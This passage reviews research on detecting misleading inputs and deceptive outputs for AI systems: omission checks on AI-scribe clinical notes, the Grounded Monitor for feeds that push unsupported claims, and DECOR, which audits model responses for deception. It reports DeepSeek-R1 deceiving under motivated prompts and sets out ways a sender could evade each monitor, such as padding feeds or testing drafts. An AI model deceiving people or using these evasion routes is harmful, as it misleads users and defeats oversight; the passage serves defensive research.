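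1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript of the consultation, without seeing the note. This produces about 39 facts.
2. A further check drops duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and decides whether the note states it fully, partly or not at all. It looks again for any fact that seems to be absent.
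4. The system flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

The researchers also used an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, to search for a good single prompt. The best prompt it found told the model to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, which is much the same procedure. This prompt worked only when the model had room to reason.

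| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Optimised prompt, no reasoning | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| Optimised prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Four-step procedure | 24.6% | 2.7% |

The reasoning prompt detected 58.9 per cent of omissions of critical facts, and the four-step procedure detected 39.7 per cent. The prompt is also cheaper, at under 5 cents a note compared with 45 cents, but it returns only a score. The four-step procedure identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check an omission, such as an unrecorded allergy, without rereading the whole transcript.

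A flag from the four-step procedure multiplies the odds that a note has an omission by about 9 (24.6 divided by 2.7). A pass multiplies them by 0.77, which is barely informative. A hospital should therefore check flagged notes for omissions, but not assume that a note is complete because it passed.

The list accounts for only part of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, it rated the damaged note below its intact version 63 per cent of the time, up from 57 per cent without the list. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised this to 79 per cent. Averaging the verdicts lost much of the benefit, because one missing fact out of 38 lowers the average by less than 3 points. On a held-out set of notes, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 per cent of omissions, while an average with the same false-alarm rate caught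 7.6 per cent.

A physician reviewed ten notes on which the four-step procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the procedure every time. The result is encouraging but not independent, because the physician co-wrote the paper, and the ten notes were a selected group. Some flags also overstate urgency: the same physician, grading blind, rated only one of ten flagged facts as critical, although all ten were clinically important.

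Both methods did badly when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading. The four-step procedure flagged none of 57 such notes, and the reasoning prompt flagged four. The four-step procedure was also weak at spotting additions and alterations, since a false statement doesn't make a note less complete, so a hospital would need a separate check for those.

The thresholds didn't carry over to real notes either. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes written by commercial AI scribes. The four-step procedure flagged 51.7 per cent of the notes in which a panel of models had verified an omission, but also 22.4 per cent of the notes that the panel had cleared. The reasoning prompt flagged 85.1 and 44.2 per cent. Real notes leave out many things at once, and some of the cleared notes may have had omissions that the panel missed. After the researchers reset its threshold, the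 reasoning prompt flagged 32.2 per cent of the notes with verified omissions and 5.2 per cent of the cleared notes. A company adopting either method would need to reset the threshold using its own documents that had already been checked for omissions.

### When there is no transcript

Both methods replace the question "is anything missing?" with questions about specific facts taken from the transcript. The valve buyer has no equivalent of the transcript, because the supplier keeps the failure log. The buyer's best substitute is a list of what a safety report should contain, such as the number of valves delivered, failures and injuries, the dates of each, and the plants the audit covered.

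"We delivered 4,000 valves in three years and moved to a new plant last year" fails the check against that list because it gives no failure count. But a report of nine failures instead of twelve would pass, because the list shows only that there should be a number. The list also can't include facts that nobody anticipated. If the supplier had changed the alloy in its springs without announcing it, a list written before the change would probably not mention alloys. Fox and colleagues' figures don't show how well this version works, because their lists came from a full record of the conversation.

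A buyer can strengthen the list by writing it into the contract. A supplier that must complete a form with a box for failures has to give a number, leave a visible blank or lie. The buyer then also knows that the supplier has the figure, and according to game theory, silence should count heavily against a sender under that condition.

A system with neither a source nor a list to check against has few options. It can ask the sender, look for someone else who knows, or lower its confidence according to what the sender would gain by staying silent. Visible placeholders helped models in AbsenceBench, but whoever inserts a placeholder must already know where the gap is.

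### Checking whether the evidence establishes the claim

A report can contain every fact on the list and still suggest a connection that doesn't exist. Hu and colleagues built Grounded Monitor for this problem. It takes a feed of posts and a claim, and has GPT-4.1-mini give each post one of four labels:

- *grounds*, if the post, when accurate, establishes the claim by itself
- *abductive*, if it makes the claim plausible without establishing it
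- *undermines*, if it counts against the claim
- *irrelevant*, if it has no bearing on the claim

Let *g*, *a* and *u* be the numbers of posts with the first three labels, and *n* the number of posts in the feed. The monitor measures how strongly the feed promotes the claim with

*S* = (*g* + *a* − *u*) / ⌈*n*/2⌉

where ⌈*n*/2⌉ is half the number of posts, rounded up, and *S* can't go below 0 or above 1. The monitor warns when *S* is at least 0.5 and *g* is zero, which means that the feed pushes the claim but no post establishes it.

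One example is the claim that an independent auditor has passed the supplier's new plant. The supplier's two statements are "We opened a new plant last year" and "An independent auditor has passed our production". Each statement makes the claim more plausible without establishing it, so *a* is 2, *S* reaches its maximum of 1, and the monitor issues a warning.

In the test, the monitor flagged 91.1 per cent of 158 misleading feeds and 4.4 per cent of 158 ordinary ones. The ordinary feeds were an easy comparison because the researchers had drawn reports of the same event at random, put them in date order and checked them against a rumour that most of them didn't support. The average *S* was 0.09 for these feeds and 0.90 for the misleading ones. The 4.4 per cent rate therefore shows that the monitor rarely flags a feed when nobody is promoting the rumour.

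A harder comparison uses 80 feeds composed by the same procedure to promote *true* claims. Their average *S* was 0.89, so they promoted their claims about as strongly as the misleading feeds did. Only 38.8 per cent contained a post that established the claim. If the monitor flagged the other 61.2 per cent as often as it flagged similar misleading feeds, it would flag about 60 per cent of the feeds that promote true claims.

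Some of those warnings would be justified, since a claim can be true without the feed establishing it. Others would be false alarms, because the monitor doesn't combine posts. Suppose the supplier writes "The new plant opened in March" and "The auditor inspected all our plants in June". Together these establish that the auditor inspected the new plant, but neither does so alone, so the monitor would warn. Three quarters of the rumours in the test were claims about a single fact, such as a number or a name. A recommendation to renew a contract normally depends on several facts, so false alarms could be more common in purchasing than in the test.

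### Did the warnings improve decisions?

Hu and colleagues then showed the warnings to four small models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two DeepSeek-R1 models. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on the original feeds, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on new feeds with invented names.

Besides receiving the warning, models in the monitored condition could answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for a rumour. The warning told them to prefer this answer to "true" when the posts only suggested the claim. Models without the monitor could answer only "true" or "false". Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra option, which a company could add without any monitor.

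The mix of claims also favours cautious models. There were 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so a model that accepted nothing would have been right 66.4 per cent of the time. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3 and 76.8 per cent on the feeds with invented names, at best about ten points higher than accepting nothing, and all four scored lower on the original feeds. A fairer test would offer "uncertain" in both conditions and use equal numbers of rumours and true claims.

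Grounded Monitor has one clear advantage over a filter that deletes the most influential posts, because it leaves all the evidence in place. It requires one extra model call per post. It also has to be given the claim to check, so a purchasing system would draft its conclusion first and then run the monitor on it.

### Auditing a model's report against its source

When the buyer's own system summarises the supplier's file, the buyer has both the file and the summary and can compare them. DECOR, the method of Cai and colleagues, makes this comparison using the four dimensions of Information Manipulation Theory. One model splits the source into single facts and gives each a weight from 1 to 3 (decisive). Another scores how the response treats each fact for quantity, quality, relation and manner, using 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1. If *mᵢ* is the average of the four scores for fact *i* and *wᵢ* is its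 weight, the deception index is

*M* = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

In one case, a model had to promote a new private college that had no elite partnerships. The model omitted this fact and described the college's partnerships as "actively expanding". DECOR gave the response the worst possible score for quantity on that fact.

Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to prompts that gave it some reason to deceive. Two specialists had labelled each response as deceptive or honest. With GPT-4o as the auditing model, DECOR gave a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than an honest one 93.5 per cent of the time. Asking GPT-4o whether the response was deceptive achieved 89.9 per cent, and the best rival method 93.1. The auditing model mattered more than the method, since DECOR's results ranged from 87.5 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.1 to 97.4 with Claude Opus 4.6. On 47 conversations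 with several turns, DECOR with GPT-4o reached only 65.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

Many of the prompts also stated the motive, which made the deception easier for the auditor to find. In one, a marketing manager explains that similar headphones sell for about $80 and that the aim is to create the illusion of a steep discount. A supplier's file would not include such a statement, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that everyday deception gives fewer signals.

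The averaging could hide a serious omission, as it did with the clinical notes. Suppose a source has one decisive fact and nine facts of weight 2. A summary reports the nine faithfully but leaves out the decisive one, which scores 1 for quantity and 0 on the other dimensions. The index is then about 0.04 (0.75 divided by 21) on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule like Fox and colleagues', which flags any missing critical fact, would avoid the problem.

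DECOR also missed a case that closely resembles paltering. A customer with sensitive skin asks for advice from a salesperson who earns more commission on Product A than on the more suitable Product B. The salesperson admits that A isn't made for sensitive skin and offers a test, but still steers the customer towards A. DECOR scored the response zero on every dimension for every fact. Because the statements were accurate and the drawback was disclosed, comparing facts did not reveal the steering.

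### A sender who knows the defence

In their main experiments, all five groups prepared the misleading material without adapting it to the defence. Zhang and colleagues used fixed wordings, Fox and colleagues chose which facts to remove, and Hu and colleagues left their feeds unchanged when they added the monitor. Hwang and colleagues slanted each text against the preference of the undefended model. Cai and colleagues took their prompts from an existing benchmark, and warn that someone could train a model to avoid the signals DECOR detects. The measured gains therefore apply to a sender who is unaware of the defence or can't respond to it.

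The weaknesses of each method suggest what an informed supplier might try.

| Defence | A way round it | Reason to think it might work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stating both probabilities | Choose the period with the best record | The method keeps the sender's figure |
| Checking for listed facts | Leave a fragment of the bad news in place | The reasoning prompt caught 53.3% of complete removals but 27.9% when a fragment remained |
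| Grounded Monitor | Add true but irrelevant posts | Extra posts lower *S* |
| DECOR | Admit a drawback, then steer past it | The skin-care response scored zero |

The figures for clinical notes come closest to a measurement here, although nobody in that experiment was trying to evade detection. For Grounded Monitor, *S* is at its maximum in a feed of seven posts, of which five suggest the claim and two are irrelevant. Adding 14 irrelevant posts brings the total to 21 and lowers *S* to 5/11, or 0.45, and the warning disappears. The padding might also make the feed less persuasive. When Hu and colleagues compared feeds of different lengths, GPT-4.1-mini's acceptance peaked at intermediate lengths and then declined, although the feeds also differed in content.

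Even more simply, a sender who can run the defence privately can keep testing drafts until one passes. If a monitor flags 91.1 per cent of drafts, at least one of ten independent drafts will get through 61 per cent of the time. Real drafts would resemble one another, so the chance would probably be lower, and a draft that passes still has to persuade. Even so, a company has good reason not to give suppliers unlimited access to its checking system.

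### Independent sources and provenance

One safeguard outside the model is an independent source, which is hard for the sender to adapt to because the sender doesn't write it. In *MisleadQA*, a single correct statement nearly always stopped a true but irrelevant one from misleading AI models, which supports this safeguard. Finding such a source takes time and money, though, and sometimes there is none.

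The sources have to be actually independent, and websites that copy the same press release are not. A provenance record would show the copying, as well as who wrote a passage and what they stand to gain, which the model needs to interpret an omission.

Hu and colleagues propose a further kind of record, in which each summary marks the conclusions that come straight from a source and the connections that a model added. A later reader could then see that "the auditor passed the new plant" was an inference, and could trace what else to correct if it turned out to be wrong. Their experiments don't measure the effect of such a record. Experiments on source labels show that models respond to who seems to be speaking, but this supports a full record only indirectly. Provenance also doesn't prevent omission, since a signed and genuine report from the supplier can still leave out twelve failures.

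### Competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer devised a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop intelligence analysts from settling on their first idea. The analyst lists several explanations, sets each piece of evidence against all of them, and gives most weight to evidence that fits some explanations and not others. Applied to the valves, it might look like this:

| Evidence | If the new plant is safe | If the new plant is unsafe |
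| --- | --- | --- |
| An auditor passed the old plant | Expected | Expected |
| The supplier answers a question about the new plant by citing that audit | Possible, if the supplier misread the question | More likely |
| The supplier gives no failure count since the move | Possible, if nobody has compiled one | More likely |

The audit does not help decide between the two hypotheses because it would look the same under either. That leaves the supplier's evasive answer and its silence, which a plain summary of the file would probably not mention. The argument for using the method with AI systems is a logical one, since it makes the system consider a hypothesis that the sender would rather it ignored. A language model can fill in such a table in seconds. But if the same model that missed the significance of a silence also decides what each silence means, the table may make its mistaken analysis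 look more thorough without correcting it.

### Recommendations from CSET and IAPS

CSET has recommended safeguards for military decision-support systems, as have Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Both sets of recommendations rest on expert judgement, not on trials that measured the safeguards' effect.

CSET advises commanders to set conditions for when and where a system may be used, to train and examine its operators, and to certify units regularly. It also recommends that each unit have an officer responsible for AI and document errors and harms. The conditions for use seem especially relevant to deception. A commander might rely on a system to track friendly supplies, where few people have reason to mislead it, but restrict its use for questions about an enemy's intentions.

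Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target at each stage, and would require systems to keep readable records of their reasoning. They recommend research into finding and fixing adversarial manipulation, and tests in realistic simulations under time pressure.

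Records of a model's reasoning could help reviewers spot unsupported links. In the *Charlie Hebdo* case, an alert reviewer would have seen from the model's appeal to the timeline where the inference was weak. Such records would help less against omission, because they are unlikely to mention a fact the model never received. Reviewing every target gives people more chances to catch a mistake, but it uses up the time the system was supposed to save. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary also has nothing to check it against.

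Training can also make decisions worse if it makes operators more suspicious of the system's advice in general. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time. An operator who becomes one percentage point less likely to accept its good advice has to become nine points more likely to reject its bad advice to break even. A course that teaches only how machines fail might not achieve that, so operators also need practice at recognising when the system is right.

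### Exercises with planted deception

Exercises are the most direct way for an organisation to find out whether its defences work. The organisers would mix misleading files with genuine ones and record how often staff reject bad recommendations and how often they reject good ones. The misleading files should include omissions, slanted wording and vague statements as well as false reports, because staff who catch forgeries may still overlook a missing page. The people writing the misleading files should know which defences the staff use and be able to revise their drafts, as a determined opponent would.

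Such an exercise needs more cases than a unit might expect. If staff catch 15 of 20 planted files, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 53 to 89 per cent. The exercise can also overstate that rate, because people who know about the planted files will look harder than usual. Organisers could reduce this effect by adding occasional test files to routine work, provided that someone removes each one before anybody acts on it.
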